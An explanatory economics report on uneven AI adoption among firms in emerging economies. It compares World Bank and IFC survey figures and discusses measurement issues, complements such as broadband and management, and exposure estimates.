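# Why firms in emerging economies adopt AI unevenly: digital infrastructure, organisational capability and the investment climate

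## Firms in emerging economies and the AI tools within their reach

Artificial intelligence (AI) loosely refers to software that finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions, produce text and images, or carry out tasks. Businesses in almost every country can now get some form of it, but they use it very unevenly. In emerging economies (countries whose income per person the World Bank classes as low or middle), some firms use AI in several parts of the business, others occasionally open a chatbot, and many use no AI. Economists have looked for the causes in electricity and internet connections, firms' records and software, management, lack of knowledge about the tools, and the investment climate, meaning the finance, regulation, trade access, competition and legal security that affect whether investing is worthwhile.

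### The firms

Most businesses in poorer countries are very small. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 percent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and over half work for themselves, according to the World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its first full study of AI in these economies. Most are in farming, shops or hospitality.

*Small Matters* (2019), a report by the International Labour Organization, draws on household and labour-force surveys from 99 countries, which collect data from people rather than firms. In low-income countries, 54 percent of workers were self-employed with no employees, compared with 11 percent in high-income countries. Businesses with 10 to 49 workers provided 3 percent of employment in low-income countries and 25 percent in high-income ones. The shortage of businesses this size matters for technology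 adoption because a business of twenty or thirty people is roughly the smallest that can spare someone to look after its accounts and computers. Emerging economies also differ considerably from one another. The self-employed made up 67 percent of employment in South Asia, while enterprises with 50 or more workers provided 46 percent in East Asia and the Pacific.

A firm is formal if it has registered with the state, usually with a tax office or company register, and informal if it has not. Statistical offices define this slightly differently, so comparisons between countries are rough. The ILO estimated that the informal sector accounted for 85 percent of employment in low-income countries and 18 percent in high-income ones. Most informal businesses are tiny, though some have 50 workers or more.

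Surveys of firms mostly leave out informal businesses, such as unlicensed tomato sellers, because these businesses are not on the lists that surveyors sample from. According to the World Bank's *Methodology* for its Enterprise Surveys, the samples come from the registers of statistical offices, tax authorities or licensing agencies, and cover registered private firms outside farming with five or more workers. Finding unregistered businesses is slow and is done one city at a time. The Bank's contractors lay a grid over a map of the city, pick squares at random and list every informal business in each, continuing into neighbouring squares wherever they find many.

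Estimates of small businesses' share of employment vary greatly with the survey used. An earlier ILO study using Enterprise Survey data put firms with 5 to 49 employees at around 40 percent of employment in low-income countries. The household surveys later put the self-employed and businesses of under ten people alone at 80 to 90 percent in the poorer country income groups. The World Bank's 2026 AI survey, the largest new source on the subject, has the same five-employee minimum as the Bank's other firm surveys. It covers more than 4,200 formal firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and, for comparison, the United States. Its percentages of "firms" therefore describe the upper part of the business population and exclude businesses such as street stalls.

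### The tools, from least to most demanding

Specialists usually sort AI tools by what they produce. Predictive AI forecasts an outcome or assigns a score, such as the risk that a borrower will default. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or computer code, normally in reply to a typed request. Agentic AI plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. Business owners will find it more useful to sort the tools by what a firm needs in order to use them.

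One imaginary business is a grocery with three workers in a provincial town. Its owner writes sales and customers' debts in a notebook. Another imaginary business makes plastic food containers, employs 80 people, sells to supermarkets and keeps its accounts on a computer.

**A chatbot on a phone.** A chatbot lets people make requests of an AI model in ordinary language, typed or spoken. The model usually runs in a distant data centre, so the phone only has to send the question and show the answer. The grocer needs a charged phone, a signal, some money for data, a language that the model handles well, and an idea of what to ask. She could photograph two wholesalers' price lists and ask which is cheaper, or get help wording a message to customers who owe money. She can do this even though she keeps her records in a notebook. The World Bank found that 21 percent of Nigerian firms with mainly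 handwritten records use AI in some form, most of them through chatbots on mobile phones. What the Bank calls "small AI" includes services that work by text message or voice call on a basic phone, and models compact enough to run on a handset with no connection. A sales clerk at the container factory might use the same chatbot to translate a buyer's email, but it has no information about the factory's orders unless the clerk pastes it in.

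**AI built into bought software.** The supplier has done the technical work in products such as an accounting package that sorts expenses into categories or a till system that predicts which goods will run out. But the firm's business must already pass through the software. The grocer would have to replace the notebook with a till application on a tablet, pay a subscription, and enter every sale for months, including those made during a power cut, before the software had enough data to make a forecast. The factory's accounts are already digital, so it may only have to pay for an extra module and make sure that the stock on the screen matches the stock in the warehouse.

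**Automated workflows and agents.** An automated workflow is a fixed series of steps, at least one of which AI handles. For example, when an order arrives by email, a model picks out the items and quantities, and other software enters the order and issues the invoice. An AI agent works out the steps itself and uses other software or the web along the way. For either, the firm has to connect the tool to its email, stock records and payments, decide what it may do without a person's approval, and make someone responsible for catching mistakes. An agent could in principle reorder the grocer's rice, but only if the shop has a digital stock count and the wholesaler takes orders online. The factory has enough digital systems to connect. Its more likely problem is that only the purchasing manager knows the rules for buying raw plastic (which supplier to trust, when to pay early), and someone has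 to write them down first.

**Models trained on the firm's own data.** A firm can fine-tune a general model, which means training it further for a particular job, or train a predictive model on its own records. The factory might want a camera at the end of the line to spot cracked lids. For that it needs a large set of photographs that people have labelled as good or faulty, staff or a contractor to train the model, and a test on photographs that were not used in training. It then has to repeat the test from time to time, because accuracy tends to fall as conditions move away from those in the training data. The World Bank gives an example from medicine, in which a tool for detecting an eye complication of diabetes rejected more than 20 percent of the pictures that nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from the lighting in the training images. Light from a skylight could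 cause the same problem in a factory. The grocer would almost certainly do better with a forecasting tool built by somebody else, since three years of sales from one shop is very little data.

Depth of adoption is how far a firm has gone beyond occasional use of AI. Deeper adoption costs more but does not always bring a larger return. A grocer who uses a chatbot well may gain more from it than a factory does from an inspection camera it has abandoned.

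### Complements and general-purpose technologies

Most of the things the two businesses lacked in these examples are what economists call complements, meaning things that make AI more valuable to a firm. What counts as a complement depends on the tool. Digital sales records add little to a chatbot that drafts messages, but a sales forecast is impossible without them.

Economists expect AI to need many complements because they regard it as a general-purpose technology, like steam power, electricity or the internet. Such technologies spread through the whole economy, keep improving, and lead people to invent complements, which can take a long time. Factories had to rearrange their floors before electric power helped them much, according to the World Bank, and businesses spent years changing their working routines before computers raised productivity.

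### Exposure: how much work AI could touch

Firms also differ in how much of their work AI could help with at all. Exposure is the share of work made up of tasks that AI could do or assist, whether or not anyone uses it. Researchers begin with a database that breaks each occupation into tasks. Human experts, or a language model, then score every task for how far AI could perform it, and the scores for the tasks are combined into one for the occupation:

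exposure of an occupation = (sum of its task scores) ÷ (number of tasks)

Suppose the grocer's job consists of five tasks, with these exposure scores on a scale from 0 to 1: serving customers (0.1), filling shelves (0), collecting debts (0.2), ordering goods (0.6) and keeping accounts (0.8). Her occupation's exposure is the average of these scores, 0.34. Researchers then calculate a country's exposure by averaging across occupations, weighted by the number of people in each.

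Eloundou and colleagues score a task by whether a language model could match a person's work on it in less than half the time. Gmyrek and colleagues score 3,123 tasks in 436 occupations and also consider how much the scores vary within an occupation. AI might replace a worker if nearly all the tasks in the job score high, but it is more likely to help with part of the job if the scores are mixed. Using this kind of measure, the World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries and assist in a further 16.2 percent. In high-income countries, it could automate 14.2 percent, largely because a smaller share of people there do manual work.

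The six versions of the exposure measure that the Bank compares agree fairly well, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.91. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because researchers build the measures in much the same way and could repeat the same errors. The task lists are also fixed while AI keeps changing, and a list that assumes bookkeepers use computers is a poor description of the work of a bookkeeper who uses a paper ledger. Exposure measures what is technically possible and leaves out the price of data and the state of the power supply, which is one reason actual use can fall far short of it.

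### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output, or often just sales, per worker. Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs combined, chiefly labour and capital such as machines, buildings and software. A common way to write it is

A = Y ÷ (K^α × L^(1−α))

where Y is output, K capital, L labour, and α the weight given to capital, often about one third.

Labour productivity and total factor productivity can rise by different amounts. Suppose a container factory with 80 workers produces $1.6 million of output a year, or $20,000 per worker. It buys inspection cameras and new machinery that increase its capital by 20 percent, and output rises by 10 percent with the same staff. Labour productivity therefore rises by 10 percent. But the combined inputs have grown by about 6.3 percent (1.2 to the power of one third), so total factor productivity rises by only about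 3.5 percent. The rest of the gain came from having more equipment. Sales per worker has a further weakness as a measure, since it also rises when a firm only raises its prices.

### Arrival and intensity of use

Earlier technologies give some reason to be careful with the news that AI has "reached" a country. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, followed 25 major technologies of the last two centuries across 139 countries and separated the time a technology took to arrive from the intensity with which the country went on to use it. They did so from the shape of its growth curve. In simplified form,

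y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use (such as telephone lines), t is the year, τ is the year of invention, and D is the adoption lag, the number of years the technology took to arrive. A longer lag moves the curve to the right and changes how sharply it bends. Lower intensity moves the whole curve down, through β₁, after corrections for the country's income and its late start. The bend fades over time but the difference in height remains, so a country can have had telephones for a century and still have few of them for its income.

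On average the lag was 42 years, and countries outside the West used the technologies about 47 percent as intensively as Western ones. Over two centuries, poor countries got new technologies sooner and sooner after rich ones, but the gap in intensity of use widened. Western incomes were 1.9 times those elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri fed the two technology trends into a model of economic growth, it reproduced about three quarters of the increase in the income gap. That figure depends on the model, and the paper leaves open why intensity of use diverged. In slides for an earlier version under the same title, Comin and Mestieri (2014) suggested a vicious circle in which people learn to use a technology profitably by using it, so countries that used the early industrial machines less also learned less and fell further behind with later technologies.

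Newer technologies may not follow this pattern. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies, adding recent digital and renewable-energy ones. The average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented after 2000. Intensity in developing economies was still 53 percent of the level in advanced ones, but the gap showed signs of closing for the post-2000 group. This evidence is tentative because intensity has had little time to diverge for those technologies.

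AI has reached developing countries faster than earlier technologies did. The internet reached 3 percent of the population in developing countries six years later than in rich ones. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, launched in November 2022, the World Bank puts the delay at five months. Its estimate relies on a count of devices and internet addresses that includes some people more than once. These delays measure only how soon a technology arrives. Under the model that Fink and colleagues use, the intensity of AI use would depend on how many firms adopt it and how much each firm uses it.

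## What counts as adopting AI, and how many firms have done it

Most surveys count a firm as having adopted AI if it reports using at least one AI tool in its operations. The adoption rate is the share of firms for which this is true:

adoption rate = Σ(wᵢ × aᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ

Here aᵢ is 1 if firm i reports using AI and 0 if it does not, and the weight wᵢ is the number of firms in the country that firm i represents. Surveyors need the weights because they deliberately interview more large firms than a random sample would include.

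After weighting, a firm with six employees counts as much as one with 6,000, so the adoption rate can be a poor guide to how many people work in firms that use AI. Suppose a town has 90 firms with 10 workers each and 10 firms with 200 each, and that 20 percent of the small firms and 60 percent of the large ones use AI. The adoption rate is 24 percent, but the adopters employ 48 percent of the town's workers, though most of those employees may never use AI themselves.

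### Access, private use, trials and depth

Many firms have access to AI but have not adopted it. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* reports that more than three quarters of firms in six emerging economies already use messaging apps, social media and ordinary office software. These firms have most of what they need to use a chatbot, yet only a fifth of firms in those countries use one.

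Private use by employees is harder to classify. In the imaginary food-container factory, a sales clerk might translate buyers' emails with a chatbot account on her own phone. If the manager who answers the survey doesn't know this, the factory counts as a non-adopter. Another manager might know of one such clerk and answer yes. Purchased software with built-in AI causes a similar problem, since a bookkeeper may not know that AI sorts the expenses.

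Counts of chatbot users don't rely on managers' guesses, but they measure people rather than firms, so they are weak evidence of how many firms have adopted AI. Using web traffic, the World Bank estimates that nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT by April 2025. The share was only 0.7 percent in low-income countries, and it reached 4.7 percent in the lower-middle-income group and 5.8 percent in the upper-middle-income one. The traffic data miss most use in China, which lowers the upper-middle-income figure, and don't distinguish business use from schoolwork.

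If a factory tries a forecasting tool for two weeks and drops it, it counts as an adopter under a survey question about whether it has ever used AI, but not under one about current use. A single adoption rate also hides large differences in depth of use, because it counts a firm with a chatbot open in the sales office the same as one that lets software agents handle its purchasing.

### The World Bank's survey of 2026

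The World Bank's survey reached 1,355 firms in India, 777 in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 360 in Kenya, 360 in Thailand and 358 in Jordan, with 392 in the United States for comparison. All the firms are in manufacturing, construction or services. The Bank calculates a rate for each country and then takes a simple average of the six emerging economies' rates, so Jordan counts as much as India.

The World Bank (2026) catalogues the data as an Enterprise Survey "Follow-up on Artificial Intelligence 2026". A follow-up normally goes back to firms that answered an earlier survey. If this one did, it will have missed firms that opened in the last year or two, which are probably among the keener users of AI. *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026), which documents the data and code behind the report's charts, also lists files for two countries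 beyond the six, Malaysia and Türkiye, but neither appears in the report's figures on firms.

The national samples are large enough to show big differences and too small to show fine ones. For a simple random sample of 360 firms with an adoption rate of 40 percent, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 360) ≈ 0.05

or 5 percentage points either way. Weighting usually widens it.

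The World Bank reports chatbots separately from a second category, which combines AI agents with automated workflows and processes.

| Share of firms using the tool (%) | Six emerging economies | United States | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, all firms | 20 | 34 | 14 |
| Chatbot, 5–19 workers | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Chatbot, 20 or more workers | 27 | 51 | 24 |
| Agents or process automation, all firms | 10 | 24 | 14 |
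| Agents or process automation, 5–19 workers | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| Agents or process automation, 20 or more workers | 14 | 42 | 28 |

Small firms in the six emerging economies are not very far behind small American firms in using AI, and most of the gap comes from firms with 20 or more workers. In the United States, firms of that size are twice as likely as smaller ones to use a chatbot and three times as likely to use agents or automation. Size makes much less difference in the six emerging economies, where a firm with 20 or more workers is about as likely to use either kind of tool as an American firm with fewer than 20.

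One might suspect that American firms are simply bigger. The published rates allow a rough check, because the rate for all firms is an average of the rates for the two size groups, weighted by how many firms are in each. For American chatbot use,

24s + 51(1 − s) = 34

which gives a share of small firms, s, of about 63 percent. The same sum for the six countries gives 70 percent. If the United States had 70 percent small firms and kept its own rates within each group, its overall rate would fall from 34 to about 32 percent. The mix of small and larger firms therefore accounts for only about 2 of the 14 points. This check has a weakness: "20 or more workers" covers everything from a bakery to a car maker, and the American firms in that group may well be much larger on average.

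### Measuring depth

To measure depth, the World Bank built an index of AI sophistication from four conditions:

- whether the firm has adopted any AI
- whether its AI includes agents, process automation or AI-driven robots
- whether it uses AI for more advanced tasks, such as writing software, or in several business functions
- whether anyone, inside or outside the firm, has customised the tool for it

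A grocer who asks a chatbot to compare two price lists would meet only the first. The container factory would meet at least the first and last if a contractor trained an inspection camera on photographs of the factory's lids. The Bank sets the score of American firms with 20 or more workers at 100 and measures the other scores against it.

The Bank then compares the six countries with the United States on digital readiness, adoption of any AI, and sophistication. It measures digital readiness by averaging the shares of firms that have a website, that use messaging apps and that use standard office software. Small firms in the six countries trail small American ones by 3 points in digital readiness, and larger firms trail by 6. The gaps for small and larger firms are 9 and 24 points for adoption of any AI, and 13 and 48 points for sophistication.

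The gap widens as the measure gets more demanding, and it widens most among larger firms. But the jump from 24 to 48 exaggerates the change, because the first number is a difference in percentage points and the second is relative to an American score of 100. The adoption rate of larger American firms is well below 100 percent, though it must be at least 51 percent, since that many use a chatbot. If it is about 60 percent, a gap of 24 points means that larger firms in the six countries are 40 percent less likely to use AI, which is fairly close to their 48 percent shortfall on the index. A firm without AI also meets none of the four conditions, so much of the sophistication gap probably reflects the adoption gap.

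The separate figures for agents are better evidence that adopters differ in how deeply they use AI. Among larger American firms, about eight use agents or automation for every ten that use a chatbot (42 against 51 percent). Among larger firms in the six countries, the ratio is about five to ten. The difference is smaller among small firms, with about six for every ten in the United States and five in the six countries. These ratios are only a rough guide, since some firms may use agents without a chatbot, but they suggest that larger firms in emerging economies are more likely than their American counterparts to use a chatbot without agents or automation.

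Whether a firm pays for AI is a cruder test of commitment. Reporting on a World Bank update on the Indian economy, Basu (2026), in *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low*, gives three comparisons from the survey:

| Measure | India | United States | India as a share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using any AI | 23.4% | 42.7% | 55% |
| AI Adoption Index | 0.27 | 0.85 | 32% |
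| Firms paying for AI software or subscriptions | 3.5% | 23.1% | 15% |

The AI Adoption Index used here covers spending on AI software, advanced applications, and use in core business functions, so it differs from the sophistication score. If every firm that pays for AI also uses it, about 15 percent of Indian adopters pay for AI, compared with 54 percent of American adopters.

India can look half as advanced as the United States or less than a sixth as advanced, depending on the measure. Counting only firms that pay for AI probably overstates the gap, because subscriptions priced for American offices take a much bigger share of a small Indian firm's revenue, and free chatbots are good enough for plenty of office work. A firm that drafts all its letters with a free chatbot has adopted AI without paying for it. But connecting AI to stock records or a production line usually costs money, so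 with a payment rate of 3.5 percent, it is unlikely that many Indian firms have done this.

### Have emerging economies caught up with the United States?

According to a chart title in the first chapter of the World Bank's report, AI adoption in developing countries has surged, "matching that of the United States". The fourth chapter uses the same survey but places the six countries well behind the United States. Both claims are defensible, but the first holds for only some of the countries.

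The chart in the first chapter is based on one question about when the business first started using any AI technologies. In Kenya and Nigeria, the cumulative share of firms that had started rose from below 5 percent in 2022 to about 40 percent by 2025. The American rate is about 43 percent. The 3-point difference is well within the margin of error for samples of 360 Kenyan and 392 American firms, so "matching" is a fair description for these two countries.

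In India, 23 percent of firms use AI. The share is only 12 percent in Thailand, according to a World Bank economist's remarks in Bangkokbiznews' *เวิลด์แบงก์ชี้ ‘AI ไม่ต้องใหญ่ ชู ‘Small AI’ ปลดล็อกเศรษฐกิจไทย* (2026). The spread among emerging economies, from 12 to about 40 percent, is wider than the gap between their average and the US rate. The gaps of 9 points for small firms and 24 points for larger ones imply that a little under 30 percent of firms in the six countries use some form of AI.

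The most prominent figures in the fourth chapter also cover either chatbots alone or agents or automation alone, and each is lower than the figure for any AI. In the United States, for example, 34 percent of firms use a chatbot and 43 percent use AI of some kind. The 20 percent for chatbots in the six countries is therefore not directly comparable with the 40 percent for any AI in Kenya, because the two figures use different measures and come from different groups of countries.

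The choice of countries explains more of the apparent conflict than depth of adoption does. The World Bank explains the contrast mainly by depth, describing rapid diffusion with shallow adoption. Depth is part of the explanation, but the six countries also trail by 14 points in chatbot use, which is among the shallowest forms of adoption.

The rise may also be less steep than it looks. The Bank asked firms in 2026 to recall when they had started using AI, rather than surveying them every year from 2020. A line drawn from starting dates can only go up, so it cannot show firms that tried AI and then gave it up. Firms that closed before 2026 are missing. People's idea of AI has also changed. A manager whose bank-fraud filter or route planner used machine learning in 2020 might not have called it AI, and might well date the firm's first use to its first chatbot, which would make early adoption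 look lower than it was. These problems alone probably did not produce the rise from 5 to 40 percent, and its timing fits the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

### Firms with investment funds behind them

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the arm of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, found much higher rates in a very different set of firms. In June 2025 it surveyed over 2,200 companies in more than 85 countries, as Olarte and Graf report in the World Bank's *How AI travels*. All had investment from the IFC or from private equity or venture capital funds in its portfolio. Such funds buy stakes in companies they expect to grow, and venture capital funds specialise in young ones. The IFC left out four groups of its funds, including Startup Catalyst and SME Ventures, so some of the youngest and smallest companies may be missing.

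Roughly 40 percent of the companies reported using AI. The IFC counted both internal use, such as back-office work, and external use, meaning AI in the products or services a company sells. Nine percent used it only internally, 7 percent only externally and nearly a quarter in both ways. If adoption means using AI in a firm's own operations, the figure falls to about 33 percent, because companies that use AI only in what they sell are excluded.

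AI use varied widely between industries. Among firms that described their industry as primarily technology, 64 percent used AI, compared with 16 percent of other firms. Olarte and Graf give rates of 86 percent for education technology, 73 percent for companies that sell software by subscription, 70 percent for agricultural technology, 63 percent for health technology and 54 percent for financial technology. Among traditional industries, professional services had the highest rate, at 38 percent, and the others ranged from 3 to 20 percent.

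Younger companies were also more likely to use AI. Only 10 percent of companies founded before 2000 used it, compared with more than half of those founded after 2015. But technology companies tend to be young, and the published figures do not separate age from industry, so older and younger companies in the same industry may be equally likely to use AI.

The companies in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East had the lowest rates of AI use, followed by those in South and East Asia. About half the companies in Latin America and the Caribbean, and in the emerging economies of Europe and Central Asia, used AI. The World Bank's survey found nearly the reverse, with rates of about 40 percent in Kenya and Nigeria and 12 percent in Thailand. Olarte and Graf suspect that the IFC's portfolio has too few companies from East Asia's advanced digital centres. The Bank's survey is also limited, because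 Kenya and Nigeria cannot represent all of Africa. Neither source is enough to conclude that African firms in general are ahead or behind.

The IFC repeated its survey in 2026 and found that 71 percent of 1,666 firms used AI. *Most emerging-market firms in an IFC survey use AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the sample as companies backed by venture capital or private equity, with significant operations in emerging markets. The second survey also measured how extensively firms used AI. Among firms using it internally, 57 percent were experimenting or making limited use of it, and 10 percent had embedded it across their core processes. Since internal users cannot be more than 71 percent of the sample, at most about 7 percent of all the firms had embedded AI this widely. External use was a little deeper. Among firms that put AI in their products, 45 percent were experimenting or making limited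 use of it, and 19 percent described it as central to their business.

The IFC treats the two surveys as a series. Farid Fezoua, its global director for private equity and venture capital, said in October 2026 that adoption had risen from 41 to 71 percent in a year, according to RYT9's *IMF&World Bank*. He added that more than half of adopters were still experimenting or using AI in only part of their operations.

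A rise of 30 points in a year would be remarkable, and it is worth asking whether a change in the sample could have produced it. The second sample was smaller, and the two descriptions of who was eligible are not identical. Suppose the second sample simply contained more technology companies. At the rates of June 2025, even a sample with nothing else in it would have come out at only 64 percent. Or suppose that companies without AI were less inclined to answer a survey about it. If the IFC had approached 2,200 companies again and all those that failed to reply were non-users, the true rate would still be about 54 percent:

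0.71 × 1,666 ÷ 2,200 ≈ 0.54

AI use among these companies very probably rose a lot, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Several differences together could account for more than any one alone, and a small change in the wording of the question could shift the result by several points.

### How the same countries can show 20 percent and 71 percent

The World Bank's 20 percent and the IFC's 71 percent are both for firms in emerging economies in 2026, but they differ partly because they define AI adoption differently. The World Bank's 20 percent covers only chatbots, and including every kind of AI raises it to a little under 30 percent. The IFC's figure also includes AI in products, which added 7 points in 2025.

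Firm size probably explains less of the gap than one would expect. Companies that attract investment funds are likely to be bigger than the average formal firm, and the World Bank found more AI use in firms with 20 or more workers. But only 27 percent of firms that size used chatbots, still far below the 71 percent.

The kind of firm matters far more. From the IFC's own figures for 2025, one can work out what share of its sample, d, consisted of technology companies:

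64d + 16(1 − d) = 40

The two rates imply that technology companies made up half of the IFC's sample, a much larger share than they make up of any country's businesses. If they made up 5 percent instead, the same rates would give an overall figure of about 18 percent. The 5 percent is only an illustration. The rate for ordinary firms in June 2025 may have been lower still, because traditional companies that have attracted a fund's investment are probably better run and better financed than others. Even so, the calculation brings the IFC's 40 percent close to the World Bank's figures without assuming an error in either survey.

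Timing explains most of the remaining difference between the IFC's two surveys, which were about a year apart. It does not explain the gap between 20 and 71 percent, since the World Bank's data are also from 2026. Comparisons between surveys of AI use still need to account for the month as well as the year.

Other surveys of selected groups also report high rates. *Adopted Not Embedded* (2026) surveyed 3,072 women entrepreneurs in 66 low- and middle-income countries and found that AI use was already widespread, but all of them were online and nearly two thirds had studied beyond secondary school. Estimates differ in a similar way in rich countries. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, far above the World Bank's 43 percent for the United States.

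The World Bank's survey is the better guide to ordinary formal firms in emerging economies because it samples from business registers rather than a list of investments. The IFC's surveys are more useful for studying companies that already have money, technical staff and investors who expect growth. Even among these companies, most of those that use AI internally are still experimenting with it or using it in limited ways.

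Neither covers the smallest businesses well. The imaginary grocer, with three workers, is below the World Bank's minimum of five employees and is unlikely ever to deal with a venture capitalist. Most workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses more like hers than like the container factory. Fewer than 5 percent of internet users in those countries used ChatGPT in April 2025. If the owners of the smallest businesses are like other internet users there, adoption among these businesses is probably well below the 17 percent of small formal firms that use a chatbot.

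## How a cause of adoption is told apart from a trait of adopters

In the six emerging economies that the World Bank surveyed, firms that use AI tend to be larger and better managed than those that don't, with higher sales per worker, and more of them export. Any of these traits might have led a firm to adopt AI, or it might be something that keen adopters already had in common but that didn't affect their decision. Economists call such earlier differences selection. Because of selection, finding more AI in well-managed firms doesn't show that better management would lead other firms to adopt it.

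### The decision to adopt

Economists usually treat adoption as a comparison of gains and costs. A firm adopts a tool if

expected gain, given its complements > price of the tool + cost of reorganising

Suppose the imaginary container factory is considering software that forecasts how much raw plastic it will need. The forecasts would save $6,000 a year if the factory's stock records were accurate, but only $1,000 with its present records. The software costs $1,500 a year, and recounting the warehouse and changing the purchasing routine take staff time worth another $2,000. The factory would therefore gain $2,500 with accurate records. With its present ones it would lose $2,500, or $1,000 if the software were free.

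Adoption depends on the gain the owner expects. An owner who has never heard of forecasting software expects no gain from it, even if the factory keeps good records.

Reorganising affects both the cost of adopting and the gains. Warren, Gonzalez Canosa and colleagues argue on a World Bank blog that it ultimately determines the gains. A factory that buys the software but lets its purchasing manager go on ordering by habit avoids most of the $2,000 cost but gets very little for its $1,500.

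The costs also depend on what the firm wants AI to do. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that reorganising costs more when a use of AI is new to the market than when competitors already have it, and that building a tool takes more complements than buying one. Cost savings from a tool are also easier to show than higher sales, and benefits to research are harder still to show. A firm that is ready for one use of AI may therefore be years away from being ready for another.

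A driver is a factor that makes adoption more likely when it increases and everything else stays the same. A barrier makes adoption less likely by raising its cost or lowering the expected gain. The same factor can often be described either way, with reliable power as a driver or power cuts as a barrier. A binding constraint is a barrier whose removal alone would change the firm's decision. The factory's binding constraint is the state of its stock records, since a lower software price would make no difference.

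Some firms face two barriers to adopting AI, either of which would be enough to stop them. If a government removes only one, these firms will still not adopt AI, and the government might wrongly conclude that the barrier it removed was unimportant.

### Broadband and management in a two-by-two table

A conditioning effect is a change in the effect of one factor that depends on the level of another. The simplest model that allows for one is

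P(adopt) = a + bB + cM + dBM

P(adopt) is the probability that a firm uses AI. B is 1 if the firm has broadband and 0 if not, and M is 1 if it has good management and 0 if not. P(adopt) is a for a firm with neither, a + b for a firm with only broadband, a + c for a firm with only good management, and a + b + c + d for a firm with both, where d is the interaction.

All the rates in this table are invented:

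| Invented adoption rates (%) | Poor management (M = 0) | Good management (M = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No broadband (B = 0) | 5 | 10 |
| Broadband (B = 1) | 25 | 30 if the effects merely add, 50 if the two are complements |

In both versions a is 5, b is 20 and c is 5. If firms with both have a rate of 30 percent, d is zero, and broadband raises adoption by 20 points whatever the management is like. If their rate is 50 percent,

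d = 50 − 25 − 10 + 5 = 20

and broadband raises adoption by 20 points in firms with poor management and by 40 points in firms with good management. The difference matters to a government that can afford to connect only 100 firms. When the effects merely add, it gains about 20 adopters whichever firms it picks. When the two are complements, it gains 40 by picking firms with good management.

Whether management and broadband interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. In the complements version, good management doubles the adoption rate both without broadband (from 5 to 10 percent) and with it (from 25 to 50 percent), so a researcher who works in ratios would find no interaction. In percentage points, the gain is 5 without broadband and 25 with it. Percentage points are the better scale for counting how many more firms would adopt AI under a policy.

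A positive d also does not prove that broadband makes good management more valuable. If broadband and good management each add $2,000 to the gain from an AI tool, independently of the other, and the tool costs $3,500 including reorganisation, firms with only one of them do not adopt and firms with both do. The interaction in adoption is then as large as it can be, even though good management adds the same $2,000 with or without broadband.

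### Do firms in poorer countries just do less work suited to AI?

Low adoption in poorer countries might reflect the kind of work people do there rather than broadband or management. Chatbots are of limited use for laying bricks or picking tea, and such work is more common in poorer countries. If this were the whole explanation, AI use would differ between countries about as much as exposure does, meaning how much of their work AI could be used for.

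According to the World Bank, an internet user in a high-income country is 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, while exposure to AI is three times as high. If use rose in proportion to exposure, a twelvefold gap would remain unexplained. Exposure could explain the whole gap only if use rose with more than the cube of exposure (3 to the power of 3.3 is about 36).

One ratio covers only internet users, while the other covers everyone in work. Internet users in low-income countries are probably better educated than other people there and more likely to have office jobs. Their exposure is therefore likely to be closer to that of internet users in rich countries, which would leave even more of the gap unexplained.

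The ratio of 36 is approximate, because it comes from traffic estimates by Semrush, a company that tracks visits to websites. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) gives the shares for April 2025 as 24 and 0.7 percent, a ratio of about 34. Rounding in the 0.7 alone means the ratio could be anywhere from 32 to 37.

There are larger problems with the traffic data:

- People who connect through a virtual private network can appear to be in another country.
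- Semrush covers visits that come through Google best, and covers those from other search engines less well.
- The data omit AI inside other software and most use through companies' own systems, so they understate business use, probably most in rich countries.
- Double-counting of people with several devices probably inflates the figure for rich countries most.
- Semrush revises its past estimates when it changes its methods.

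In slides on an earlier version of the work, Liu and Wang report that Semrush's ChatGPT traffic data closely follow Google searches for ChatGPT. This is somewhat reassuring, but Google search data probably miss the same people that Semrush misses.

These errors would have to be very large to close the gap. If Semrush had counted every user in high-income countries three times and every user in low-income countries once, the true ratio would still be about 12, four times the ratio for exposure. Liu and colleagues also count visits to the 60 most popular generative AI sites, and find 1.9 a month per internet user in high-income countries and 0.08 in low-income ones, a ratio of 24.

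The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that over 50 percent of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI, compared with under 10 percent in many lower-income economies. These estimates are based largely on data from Windows computers, adjusted for differences in computer ownership and for use on phones. They are consistent with the direction of the gap but cannot confirm a ratio of 36.

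Much of this use is also outside work. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed conversations with a free chatbot and found that schooling was the most common use in most countries, particularly low-income ones. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses visits to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which it describes as a measure of consumers' use. If students account for a larger share of the traffic in low-income countries, the gap in use at work is probably wider than the gap in traffic.

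The comparison is much less decisive for middle-income countries. Internet users in high-income countries were about four times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in upper-middle-income countries, and five times as likely as those in lower-middle-income ones. Among formal firms, the American rate of chatbot use is only 1.7 times the average for the six emerging economies in the World Bank's survey, none of which is a low-income country. Differences in the kind of work firms do could account for much of this smaller gap.

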